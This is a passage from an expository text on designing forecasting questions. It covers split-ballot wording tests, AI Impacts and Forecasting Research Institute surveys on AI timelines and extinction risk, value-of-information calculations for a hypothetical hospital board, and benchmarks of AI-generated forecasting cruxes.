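A *split-ballot test* can show that wording affects forecasts even when nobody has noticed a problem, whereas interviews and boundary cases reveal only the problems that somebody thinks of. The question writer drafts two or more versions of a request, each of which the principal would accept, and randomly assigns each forecaster to one. The random assignment means the groups should give similar answers unless the wording makes a difference.

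### How large a gap has to be

Suppose the hospital board's advisers want a direct forecast of C. They ask one group whether at least one of the board's hospitals will lose its clinical systems to an AI-enabled attack in the year from July. They ask another group whether all the hospitals will get through the year without such a loss. The two probabilities should add up to 100%. In this invented test, the first group's average is 30%. The second group's is 58%, which implies 42% for C. If an attack would cost 2.5 million, the break-even probability is 40%, so the board would buy the backups under the second wording but not under the first.

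Two groups would differ a little even if they answered the same question, because they contain different people. If individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 points (roughly their typical distance from the average), the gap between two groups of n people has a standard error of

20 × √(2/n) points.

With 100 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between groups is 2.8 points, so two groups given identical wording would differ by more than about 5.5 points one time in twenty. The 12-point gap is well above that limit. With ten people in each group, the limit rises to about 17.5 points, and the same gap would be weak evidence that the wording mattered. The advisers can also check the limit directly by giving a third group the first wording.

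The formula assumes that people forecast independently. On a platform that displays the running average, early forecasts influence later ones, and a hundred forecasters may provide only as much information as a handful of independent ones.

Asking the same people both versions requires fewer respondents, but they may remember their first answer and try to be consistent. Some also change their answers for reasons unrelated to the wording. When Conrad and Schober's interviewers repeated the same questions about a week later, again without explaining them, 11% of the answers changed.

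If the versions describe different events, their forecasts can differ without anyone being wrong. Forecasters should give different probabilities for Q and for a cyberattack that makes some hospital cancel operations. The board can then see from the gap that its request covers two things and that it has to choose between them. But sometimes one version logically can't be more likely than the other. An attack that closes a hospital for a month also closes it for a day, so if the group asked about a month gives a clearly higher probability, at least one group is wrong regardless of what happens.

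### All tasks or all occupations

A survey of AI researchers shows a gap of this kind that spans decades. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, about 15% of those it contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results alongside those of similar surveys from 2016 and 2022.

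One set of respondents predicted when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others predicted the "full automation of labor", when machines could do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In both definitions, the researchers told respondents to ignore work where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". In 2023 they analyzed 1,714 answers about tasks and 774 about occupations.

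The table shows when the combined forecast reached a 50% probability.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

A surgeon's job seems to consist of tasks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do the surgeon's job too. The date for occupations should therefore be about the same as the date for tasks, or earlier.

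Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two wordings. Across the three surveys, the date for tasks moved by at most 14 years and the date for occupations by at most 48. Even the smallest gap between the wordings is larger than either of these movements, which include real changes of opinion over seven years.

These dates are evidence about the effect of wording, but they are a poor guide to what researchers expect now, since the latest answers are from 2023. AI Impacts said in an October 2025 *FAQ* on its methods that it had run the survey again in 2024 and that the results were "coming soon". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one.

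### What might explain the gap

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the difference. If the two definitions refer to the same event, it is a *framing effect*, a change in people's answers caused by how a question is presented. But respondents may have thought the definitions referred to different things. "Task" may suggest something short and well specified, like reading a scan, while an occupation also includes noticing that the scan is of the wrong patient and deciding whom to tell.

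Some respondents may also have predicted when employers would actually replace people, despite the instruction not to. The April 2026 review makes this mistake when it describes the estimate for full automation as one that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". If specialists writing about the survey can misread the definition, some respondents probably did too.

The preceding questions also differed. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents predicted when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be replaced, and predict when that would happen. This may have made them focus on the hardest cases. It might even have improved their answers, because the date for "all" depends on the last occupation, not a typical one.

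The other obvious difference is that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". (The clause had already appeared in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, which reports a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013.) People who expected a war or a worse pandemic could therefore have given a later date for occupations without contradicting anyone's answer about tasks.

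The 2023 figures suggest that this explains only part of the gap. The forecast for tasks reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, so if it rose evenly in between, it stood at 30% in 2037. The forecast for occupations reached only 10% in 2037. Suppose that the two events are really the same and that only the clause separates the forecasts. Then

10% ≥ P(no disruption by 2037) × 30%,

so respondents would have had to put the chance of a major disruption within 14 years at two-thirds or more. Few of them can have been that gloomy.

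A better experiment could separate most of these explanations. AI Impacts could ask about tasks or occupations, with or without the warm-up questions, and with or without the clause about science, which makes eight versions. The 2,488 answers from 2023 would have provided about 310 for each version, and comparing the versions with and without the clause would use all the answers. The researchers would still have to ask people what they understood by "task".

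### How the survey turned answers into dates

AI Impacts also ran a cleaner test within each question. It asked half the respondents how many years it would take to reach probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked the other half for the probabilities at fixed numbers of years. In the 2023 survey, respondents who supplied years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence at 17 years, while those who supplied probabilities put it at 34. Both groups saw the same definition, so neither a difference in concept nor the clause about science can explain the gap.

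Part of the 69-year gap may also come from the statistics. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Respondents who supplied probabilities for occupations did so for at most 50 years ahead, which is 2073, so for them anything about 2116 is an extrapolation. (For tasks the furthest point was 40 years, because of a mistake that AI Impacts had made in 2016 and then kept for consistency.)

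Averaging also makes the date very sensitive to sceptics. If 10% of respondents think an event will never happen, the other 90% must give it an average probability of 56% before the combined forecast reaches 50%. If 30% think it will never happen, the rest must average 71%, which may take decades longer even though most people have not changed their minds.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgment. The way answers are combined can change the result a lot even when no curves are fitted. When Müller and Bostrom's survey asked for the year by which there was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, the median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081.

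Other changes of wording made little difference. When Grace and colleagues asked in three ways how likely human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was, the median answers were all 5% or 10%. One version asked about AI advances causing this outcome, and another asked only about people's failure to control AI systems causing it. The second event is narrower and should be less likely, but 51% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance, compared with 47% for the broader one. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten, so this is only weak evidence of inconsistency.

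### Percentages and "1 in X"

A survey by the Forecasting Research Institute produced a far larger gap. Its research director, Ezra Karger, describes the survey in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The institute had run a tournament in which experts put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and superforecasters at 1%. For comparison, it asked members of the public, who were 912 college graduates according to the institute's report. Their median was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

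The institute then gave the same people a list of about ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time it asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. The estimate for any cause had been 5%, or 1 in 20, so it fell by a factor of 750,000. The estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000.

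A gap like that can overturn a decision about a rare disaster. If the board feared an attack that would cost it 1 billion, a probability of 5% would mean an expected loss of 50 million. A probability of 1 in 15 million would mean an expected loss of about 67, which is less than the cost of discussing it.

The response format may not explain the whole difference, because the institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time. The comparison was also not a true split-ballot test, since the same people answered both times. Still, it is hard to believe that their views of the future changed so much in between.

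A follow-up suggests that the examples affected the answers. When the institute removed the rarest ones, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. They may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely, without having a number in mind. Asking for percentages could make answers too high, if people who think a risk is tiny write 1% because smaller percentages look strange. Karger mentions that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI causing extinction and then put the chance at about 15%.

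When asked for percentages, the public had given answers close to those of the experts and superforecasters. That agreement did not show whether the public would answer similarly in another format. In 2024 the institute had not yet tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. They may be less easily swayed, as Grace and colleagues suggest of their own respondents, but how much less is unknown.

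### The dispute over an expert panel

In June 2025 the same institute launched a panel that repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would then say each scenario best matched what had happened. The institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one.

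Yarrow Bouchard's first objection, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), was that panelists who expected less progress than the slow scenario described had no option to choose. In that scenario, AI could already do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and some homes had robots that could load a dishwasher. Bouchard thought this was close to artificial general intelligence, or already amounted to it.

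One of the report's authors, replying in a personal capacity, defended the question, arguing that "best matching" made the slow scenario cover anything slower and that the panelists could be trusted to understand this. The author also argued that more scenarios would make the survey longer and the answers worse, and noted that some people had the opposite complaint, that the slow scenario had already come true. If any panelists were confused, haste is unlikely to be the reason, since *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

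Bouchard later objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one panelist is certain that in 2030 the panel will split 23% for "rapid", 49% for "moderate" and 28% for "slow". Another thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everybody chooses "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. Both could answer 23% for "rapid", but the first is sure that it will not win the vote, while the second thinks there is a 23% chance that it will. The second could also reasonably answer 0%, since that is the most likely share of votes for "rapid".

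The author at first maintained that the results could be expressed as probabilities if the words "best matching" were added. By early December 2025, the institute had gone further and changed both its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. These changes settled the second objection largely in Bouchard's favor.

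The objection to the choices is still open, but the institute could settle much of it with a split-ballot test, giving a random half of the panel a fourth scenario in which AI has barely improved since 2025. If panelists understand "best matching" as the author says, the new option should take votes only from the slow scenario. If the predicted share for the rapid scenario also falls, the original choices were raising people's answers. The author said that the institute was already testing the panel for framing effects and would publish more.

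### Which version is right

A gap between answers shows that wording matters, but not which wording to choose. The forecasts of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations are 69 years apart, but that doesn't make the first too early or the second too late. Their average, around 2081, would date an event that neither group was asked about. A government planning for mass unemployment should look at what each definition leaves out. It may need neither definition, because it wants to know when employers will adopt the machines.

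When questions differ only in answer format, researchers can test which format works better. Karger suggests trying formats on rare events whose frequency is known, such as deaths from lightning or bee stings, to see which gives the most accurate answers. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats were more accurate than others. No survey can directly show whether a format that works for bee stings also works for human extinction.

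Agreement between versions is easy to overrate because the versions can share an error. Suppose the hospital's advisers test "at least five intrusions attributed to AI agents" against "five or more break-ins that the agency blames on AI agents", and both groups answer 31%. The forecasters read the two the same way, but both versions are about the agency's announcements, so they share a specification error that the test cannot detect. The test would reveal more if someone who has not seen Q drafted at least one version from the board's original request.

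### AI systems as respondents

AI forecasters make it practical to run many of these tests. The advisers could draft twenty versions of a question and put each to a model a hundred times, in separate conversations so that its answer to one version cannot affect its answer to another. Repeating a single version shows how much the model's answers vary by chance. The advisers could then assign their limited number of human forecasters to the versions that produced the largest gaps. If the board plans to rely on AI forecasts, a gap in the model's answers matters even if human forecasters would not show the same gap.

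A hundred answers from one model are not like answers from a hundred people, however. The copies share their training, and so probably share their misreadings. If the errors in any two answers have a correlation of ρ, then n answers are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. When ρ is 0.5, a thousand answers are worth about two. Models from different companies may help, but they have learned from much of the same text. FutureSearch called in a second company's model only when its three copies of Gemini disagreed about how a question should resolve, which could not catch a mistake that all three had made.

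A model may also give the same answer to two versions of a question because it treats them as paraphrases, even though people would read them differently. If the question is well known, the model may answer from memory instead of forecasting. For example, a model trained on Grace and colleagues' paper could repeat its dates of 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations, and the advisers would then mistake the surveyed researchers' framing effect for the model's own.

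## Measuring how much an answer would change the decision

Two questions with the same forecast can differ greatly in how much they help the hospital board decide. The *value of information* measures this help as the amount by which learning a question's answer lowers the expected cost of the option the board then chooses.

### What an answer is worth in money

Suppose the backups cost 1 million and prevent the whole loss, an attack without them costs 5 million, and C has a probability of 30%. If the board must choose without learning more, not buying costs it 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 million on average. Buying costs 1 million, so the board buys. It would decline only if the probability of C were below 20%.

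Now suppose the board can wait until Q resolves. With a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, Q has a 31% probability of resolving yes.

| Q resolves | How likely | Probability of C is then | Cost of buying | Expected cost of not buying | The board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 31% | 0.24 / 0.31 = 77% | 1.0 million | 3.9 million | Buys |
| No | 69% | 0.06 / 0.69 = 9% | 1.0 million | 0.43 million | Does not buy |

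The expected cost is now 0.31 × 1.0 + 0.69 × 0.43 = 0.61 million. It was 1.0 million without Q, so Q is worth 0.39 million. In general,

value of Q = min E[cost of a] − Σ P(r) × min E[cost of a | r],

where a is an option, r is one of the possible answers, E is the average weighted by probability, and each "min" picks the cheapest option. The value is never negative, because the board can always ignore the answer.

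If the board could learn C itself in advance, it would buy only in the 30% of cases where an attack was coming, at an average cost of 0.30 million. Knowing C would be worth 0.70 million. In *voi*, a software package for such calculations, Jackson and Heath call this the expected value of perfect information. Q is worth 0.39 / 0.70 = 56% as much.

The board loses the missing 0.31 million because the question writer replaced C with Q. Most of the loss comes from the 6% of cases in which Q resolves no and an attack follows. The board then pays 5 million when it could have paid 1 million, which costs it 0.06 × 4 = 0.24 million on average. In another 7% of cases, the board buys backups after a false alarm, which costs an average of 0.07 million.

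The board can use this breakdown to settle arguments about wording. With invented rates for each version, it can compare the original Q with one that also counts reports by security companies and one that counts only formal agency reports.

| Version of Q | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Lost to missed attacks | Lost to false alarms | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.39 million |
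| Also counts security companies' reports | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.44 million |
| Counts only formal agency reports | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.21 million |

The looser version is the best of the three even though it doubles the false-alarm rate, because missing an attack costs the board four times as much as an unnecessary purchase. The strictest version would probably cause the fewest disputes, but it would lose almost half of the original's value to the board.

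### A question worth nothing

Suppose another question is whether parliament will debate hospital cybersecurity by 30 June. Its hit rate is 0.4 and its false-alarm rate is 0.271, so forecasters give it 31%, the same as Q. The probability of C rises to 39% if the question resolves yes and falls to 26% if it resolves no. Both are above 20%, so the board buys the backups either way and the answer has no value for this decision.

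A board that bought backups only if the debate question resolved yes would do worse than if it had never asked. Its expected cost would be 1.21 million, because it would have no backups in most of the years when an attack was coming. Both questions have a forecast of 31%, so the forecasts can't be used to tell the worthless question from the one worth 390,000.

### The same question for different boards

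The value of Q also depends on the cost of an attack, which the board's finance director estimates at 2 million and its medical director at 10 million.

| Cost of an attack | Choice without Q | Value of Q | Value of knowing C | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | Do not buy | 0.17 million | 0.30 million | 57% |
| 5 million | Buy | 0.39 million | 0.70 million | 56% |
| 10 million | Buy | 0.09 million | 0.70 million | 13% |
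| 12 million | Buy | 0 | 0.70 million | 0% |

At 12 million, the 9% risk that remains if the answer to Q is no still justifies the purchase, so the board buys either way. The share kept therefore depends on the reader as well as the question, and a platform can't publish one figure that suits every reader.

The value can also be very sensitive to errors in the two rates. If the hit rate could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8 and the false-alarm rate anywhere from 0.10 to 0.16, the value of Q to a board facing a loss of 5 million ranges from zero to 0.39 million. It is zero when the hit rate is 0.5 and the false-alarm rate is 0.16, because the probability of C after a no is then 20.3%, just high enough for the board to buy anyway.

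Waiting for an answer may also cost money. The backups take three months to install, so a board that buys by the end of March protects its hospitals for the whole year starting in July. A board that waits until Q resolves on 30 June leaves them exposed for the first three months of that year. If attacks are equally likely at any time of the year, this adds 0.24 × ¼ × 5 = 0.30 million to the board's expected cost and lowers the value of Q from 0.39 to 0.09 million.

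If the board can't wait at all, it has to decide from the forecast alone. With the original rates, a probability of 20% for C corresponds to a forecast of 24% for Q, so the board should buy if the forecast is 24% or higher.

### Measuring a change in belief

Researchers who compare forecasting questions seldom know the costs a decision-maker faces, so they usually measure how much an answer would change a belief. This measure is also called value of information. McCaslin and colleagues' study of AI extinction risk is the largest attempt to use it to choose questions.

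The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked for events with at least a 10% chance of happening that would greatly change the interviewee's estimate of the probability of extinction, and offered $1,000 for the questions that proved most valuable. The writing team turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then rated the questions, spending about a minute on each. They later spent about 20 minutes per question on 13 of the 75 and on ten of the most popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, though one superforecaster was missing for some questions.

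Each forecaster gave P(U), the probability of extinction through AI by 2100, along with P(c), the probability that the question would resolve yes, and P(U|c), the probability of extinction if it did. The probability of extinction if it resolved no, P(U|¬c), follows from these three. The value of information is then

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + (1 − P(c)) × D(P(U|¬c), P(U)),

where D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

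D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probability q is from the old probability p and is zero when the two are equal. The formula averages the change after a yes and the change after a no, weighted by how likely each answer is. An answer that would greatly change someone's view therefore adds little to the average if it is extremely unlikely.

The scores depend heavily on how sure a person already is, because someone who puts the probability of extinction at one in a million has very little uncertainty to remove. The researchers therefore divided each score by the highest score possible for that person, which is the entropy of U, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), with p = P(U). The result, which they called the *percentage of maximum*, can be read as the share of their uncertainty that a person expects the answer to remove.

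For example, one superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 0.1% and the chance that AI systems would lock large numbers of people out of voting, banking or another important part of life by 2030 at 0.5%. This person would raise the extinction estimate to 10% if the lockout happened and lower it to about 0.05% if it didn't. The formula gives 25% of the maximum, a very high score for an event with a chance of one in 200. The score is high because futures with the lockout contribute 0.5% × 10% = 0.05% to the extinction risk, which is half of the 0.1% total.

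### What the ratings showed

Some of the average scores, as percentages of the maximum, were as follows.

| Event in the question | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response fails to reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI locks many people out of an important part of life | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
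| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Nobody has built an AGI that tests and experts judge to be aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| An AI passes the Turing test in a well-known bet (popular question) | 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| An AI matches graduate students in an exam (popular question) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

The ninefold advantage of the interview questions over the popular ones comes from the superforecasters' average scores for questions resolving by 2030 (p = .025). For later questions the ratio was eleven, but the difference between interview and popular questions was not statistically significant (p = .10).

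The interview questions unsurprisingly did better, since they were written to inform people about extinction and most of the popular questions weren't. It is more striking that even the best questions would provide so little information. The superforecasters expected the top near-term question to remove 3.55% of their uncertainty. The question with 6.34% may not resolve until 2050, which is too late for most decisions about AI.

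Both of those averages depend heavily on a single person. The superforecaster who answered 25% accounts for most of the 3.55%, and the other seven averaged about 0.5%. McCaslin and colleagues argue for keeping such answers because one outlier among eight may represent a real faction in a larger population. That is reasonable, but it means the ranking could easily change with a different eight people. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant.

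Even the same people's ratings were not stable. For questions resolving by 2030, the correlation between the one-minute scores and the 20-minute scores two months later was 0.03. In the quick round every forecaster gave the revenue question a score of zero, and in the longer round it came second. The person who gave the lockout question 25% had earlier given it 1.8%. Some of the change must come from having more time to think, but the quick scores helped decide which of the 75 questions anyone rated carefully, so the researchers may have discarded better ones. One question they had drawn at random from the bottom half of the quick ratings, as a check, came second among the experts' near-term questions.

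The experts and the superforecasters also disagreed about which questions would be informative. The experts put the probability of extinction at 16.8% on average, and the superforecasters put it at 0.25%. Experts expected to learn a great deal from whether anybody had built an aligned AGI by 2070, while superforecasters expected to learn almost nothing. Only four to six experts rated each question, so the size of this disagreement is uncertain, but there may be no single question that is best for everybody.

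A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study asked why the experts thought the lockout would make extinction more likely, when such a shock might frighten governments into acting. The institute replied that few experts had answered, and that an overlapping group in another of its studies had given the opposite answer about a different kind of warning. That group said they would *lower* their estimate of extinction if AI systems killed many people or caused great damage. Two questions written from the same request for "warning shots" can therefore move an estimate of extinction in opposite directions when they resolve yes.

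The researchers suggest asking the participants again once the 2030 questions have resolved. Until someone does, the scores measure what these people think would persuade them, which may differ from what would.

### Belief and choice

A question can change either a belief or a decision without changing the other, even when the change in belief is large. The table compares measures of the two effects for the hospital board.

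| The board learns | Cost of an attack | Share of uncertainty about C removed | Value to the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Q resolved yes | 5 million | 40% | 0.39 million |
| Whether Q resolved yes | 12 million | 40% | 0 |
| Whether parliament held a debate | 5 million | 1.3% | 0 |
| Which director is right about the cost | 2 or 10 million, equally likely | 0% | 0.20 million |

Q removes far more uncertainty about C than any of the extinction questions removed about extinction. But when an attack costs 12 million, Q is worth no more than the parliamentary debate.

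The last row is the more serious problem for anyone who ranks questions by changes in belief. If the two directors' figures are equally likely, the average cost of an attack is 6 million, and the board buys the backups. If the board could find out which director is right, it could avoid buying them when the finance director is right, and its expected cost would fall from 1.0 to 0.8 million. But the answer wouldn't change the board's estimate of whether an attack will happen, so the question would score zero. The board might find the answer within a week, without a forecaster, by adding up what its last outage cost.

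The belief measure is still useful, because a platform with thousands of readers can't calculate a separate value for each of them, and nobody knows which decisions governments will face about AI in 2030. In these cases, a question that would change many people's beliefs is a sensible choice. But McCaslin and colleagues didn't ask their participants what they would do differently if extinction were twice as likely, so the ninefold difference is not evidence that the interview questions would improve any decision nine times as much.

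### Asking an AI for the decisive questions

Interviewing experts is slow and expensive, so it would help if AI systems could identify the sub-questions a forecast depends on, which researchers often call *cruxes*.

*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes an early test at a 2023 forecasting conference. Half the people in a session wrote cruxes for hard questions, such as what share of the world's married couples will be same-sex in 2050. The other half rated a mix of these cruxes and ones from a version of GPT-3.5 that the organizers had trained for the task, without knowing the source of each. The AI's cruxes scored higher on average.

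The tournament was very small, and its scoring had a weakness. The formula was essentially the institute's, but raters gave separate probabilities for after a yes and after a no, and the organizers didn't require the numbers to be consistent. Suppose a rater first puts an event at 10% and, after thinking about a crux, says 13% whether the crux resolves yes or no. The answer makes no difference to this rater, but the crux still scores 1.4% of the maximum. The organizers defend this by arguing that a crux that changes someone's mind is informative. Thinking about the crux may well have been useful, but this rater has no reason to wait for it to resolve.

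In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can predict the points on which its own forecasts will differ. They had a model forecast the same event many times and compared the written reasoning of every pair of runs. A crux was a point on which two runs made different assumptions, such as whether a basketball team forces many turnovers. They also asked a model to name the cruxes in advance and checked how closely its list matched the cruxes found in the runs.

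To compare the lists, they took 25 cruxes from each and grouped those about the same fact. They calculated the share of groups that contained cruxes from both lists, and compared it with the share after randomly shuffling the labels showing which list each crux came from.

| | Groups with cruxes from both lists | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 59 college basketball games | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| 15 questions from Metaculus | 39.9% | 70.9% |

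Reber and colleagues describe this as doing worse than a random shuffle. Shuffling shows how much two lists would overlap if both were drawn from the same pool of cruxes. The real lists overlapped much less, so the model was predicting one kind of crux while its runs differed on another. Before one game, for example, it listed free throws as a possible deciding factor, but the runs differed on matters such as whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. The comparison doesn't mean that randomly chosen questions would have predicted the disagreements better.

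The predicted cruxes were also vaguer. When the researchers asked for more specific ones, the gap for basketball shrank from about 25 to 16 points, but only because the shuffled figure fell; the lists didn't overlap any more than before.

The forecasts on Metaculus questions are weaker evidence because GPT-5.4, which predicted the cruxes, saw only the text of each question, while the runs had searched the web. For example, some runs on whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy cited the restructuring of its rival Spirit Airlines, which GPT-5.4 could have known about only from its training. The basketball test was fairer because the predicting model had read all the scouting reports that the runs used, but that model was GPT-5.4 nano, which is small. Three open-weight models showed a gap in the same direction, and nobody has yet run the test on the largest models.

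If the result holds for larger models, the board's advisers should have an AI forecast C repeatedly and look for the assumptions on which the runs differ, rather than simply ask it what the decision depends on. One run isn't enough, since the cruxes extracted from a single basketball forecast covered only 29% of those found by comparing the others. Even nine runs may be too few, because each additional run was still adding about three new cruxes.

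However, comparing runs can't reveal an assumption that every run shares. If every run assumes that the hospitals can restore their systems from the backups within a day, the method won't flag that assumption, even though it could be wrong and have serious consequences. Reber and colleagues also count every crux equally, and leave for later work whether the gap persists when each crux is weighted by its value of information, so the cruxes that the model failed to predict might be ones that would hardly change its forecast.

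### Scoring AI-written questions against a market

In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) weight cruxes by information, using prices from the prediction market Polymarket. They asked eight models to write one crux for each of 293 resolved questions. Each crux had to resolve within a particular 30-day period, and the models saw up to ten news articles from before that period. Another AI model then worked out whether and when each crux had resolved. The score is the divergence D between the market's average price in the 24 hours before the crux resolved and its average in the 24 hours after.

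We can observe the market price after the answer that came, but not what the price would have been after the other answer. Dai and colleagues prove that this missing price doesn't bias the average score over many cruxes, as long as the price before the answer equals the probability-weighted average of the possible prices after it. They found that Polymarket prices closely satisfied this condition. A single crux's score can still be far from its true value, so the benchmark rates models, not individual questions.

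The scores are in bits, and the last column translates each one into an equivalent change for a question that starts at 50%.

| | Average score | Like a move from 50% to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best model | 0.016 | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.014 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 57% |
| A moment chosen at random | 0.007 | 55% |
| The best moment in hindsight | 0.129 | 71% |

Prices move all the time, so a crux that resolves at a random moment gets nearly half the best model's score without being informative. Only the three models in the table beat random timing by a statistically significant margin, and the researchers didn't correct for having tested eight. No model could reach the hindsight figure, because some of the largest price movements were surprises. Scores correlated strongly with general ability (0.90 across the eight models), so newer models would probably do better.

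Small differences in wording sometimes changed a crux's score a great deal. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, one market was on whether any would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6's proposed crux was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether they would arrest and charge one. The first scored 0.135 because the arrests moved the market. The charges came four days later, when traders had already adjusted, so the second scored only 0.002.

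Dai and colleagues conclude that a good crux needs the right resolution criterion as well as the right event. That is correct for a trader who wants the news early, but the score counts only information that is new to the market when a crux resolves. A principal who asked before the arrests whether anyone would be charged, and heard nothing until the answer came, would have learned almost as much from a yes as from news of the arrests. The benchmark therefore undervalues cruxes whose answers emerge gradually, and Q might be one of them if reporters usually learn of an attribution before the cyber agency publishes it.

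The researchers also tested whether the cruxes would help other forecasters, by having three smaller models forecast the Polymarket questions with and without being told a crux and its answer. Cruxes from Claude Opus 4.6 improved the models' average Brier score from 0.198 to 0.176. Cruxes from GPT-5.4 helped much less, although its benchmark score was almost as high. The researchers read GPT-5.4's high-scoring cruxes and found that many concerned public announcements or statements of intent, and few concerned concrete actions. Such announcements can move a market without being strong evidence of what will happen, which is also the main worry about Q.

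Neither Reber and colleagues nor Dai and colleagues tested their cruxes on anyone with a decision to make, so the advisers would have to add the board's costs themselves, which needn't take long for the backups. Suppose an AI proposes fifty cruxes on which a yes would make an attack more likely. The board currently intends to buy, so a crux is worth something only if a no would bring the probability of C below 20%. With C at 30%, a no must be less than 0.58 times as likely when an attack is coming as when it isn't, which means (1 − h) / (1 − f) < 0.58. This ratio is 0.22 for Q and 0.82 for the parliamentary debate, so of these two, only Q could change the decision.

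## Covering one request with several questions

Even the best wording of Q leaves out most of what the hospital board asked about. The usual remedy is to ask several narrow questions instead. A team breaks the request into *drivers*, the developments that would push the answer one way or the other, finds something measurable for each driver, collects forecasts and combines them. Tetlock proposed such clusters in 2017, hoping that questions too small to matter alone could together "tip the scales of plausibility in high-stakes debates" (quoted by Page and colleagues). Good Judgment, a company that supplies superforecasters' predictions, now offers clusters to clients. Luckbox's *Combining related forecasting questions into clusters can reveal bigger-picture insights* says that adding up the probabilities gives "a comprehensive forecast about the strategic question". That is a strong claim,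 because somebody has to choose the questions and decide how much each one counts.

### Foretell's five steps

CSET tested the idea on Foretell, a public forecasting platform that it launched in 2020. Page and colleagues wrote three scenarios for 2025 to help policymakers prepare. In "Tense Economic-Security Balance", tensions between the US and China rise while the AI industry booms. In "Virtually Integrated", tensions ease and the industry booms, and in "Domestic & Securitized", tensions rise and the industry declines. They left out the fourth combination, easing tensions and a declining industry, because they judged it unlikely after consulting experts.

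The first step was to break each scenario into predictors, trends that would precede it, such as rising US-China tensions. A trend like this can't be measured directly, so the second step was to find metrics that approximate it. The third was to collect each metric's past values and ask the crowd to forecast future ones. Foretell had about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students.

In the fourth step, the researchers calculated the *trend departure*, the difference between the crowd's forecast and a projection based only on past values. For example, the crowd expected US-China trade of $505 billion in 2021, which was $142 billion below the projection. Finally, they put the metrics on a common scale by dividing each departure by the projection's 95% confidence interval, which is wide when a metric has been erratic, and averaged the results. The interval for trade in 2021 was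 $156 billion, so the scaled departure was 142/156, or 0.9.

The table shows the four metrics for tensions. The first two sets of weights come from the brief, and the third is an added example for an analyst who cares most about military behavior.

| Metric | Departure from trend | Equal weights | Trade matters most | Military behavior matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling US-China trade | 0.9 | 25% | 50% | 10% |
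| Fewer Chinese recipients of O visas, for people of exceptional ability | 1.1 | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| More Americans with an unfavorable view of China | 0.5 | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| More Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace | 0 | 25% | 10% | 50% |
| Combined | | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

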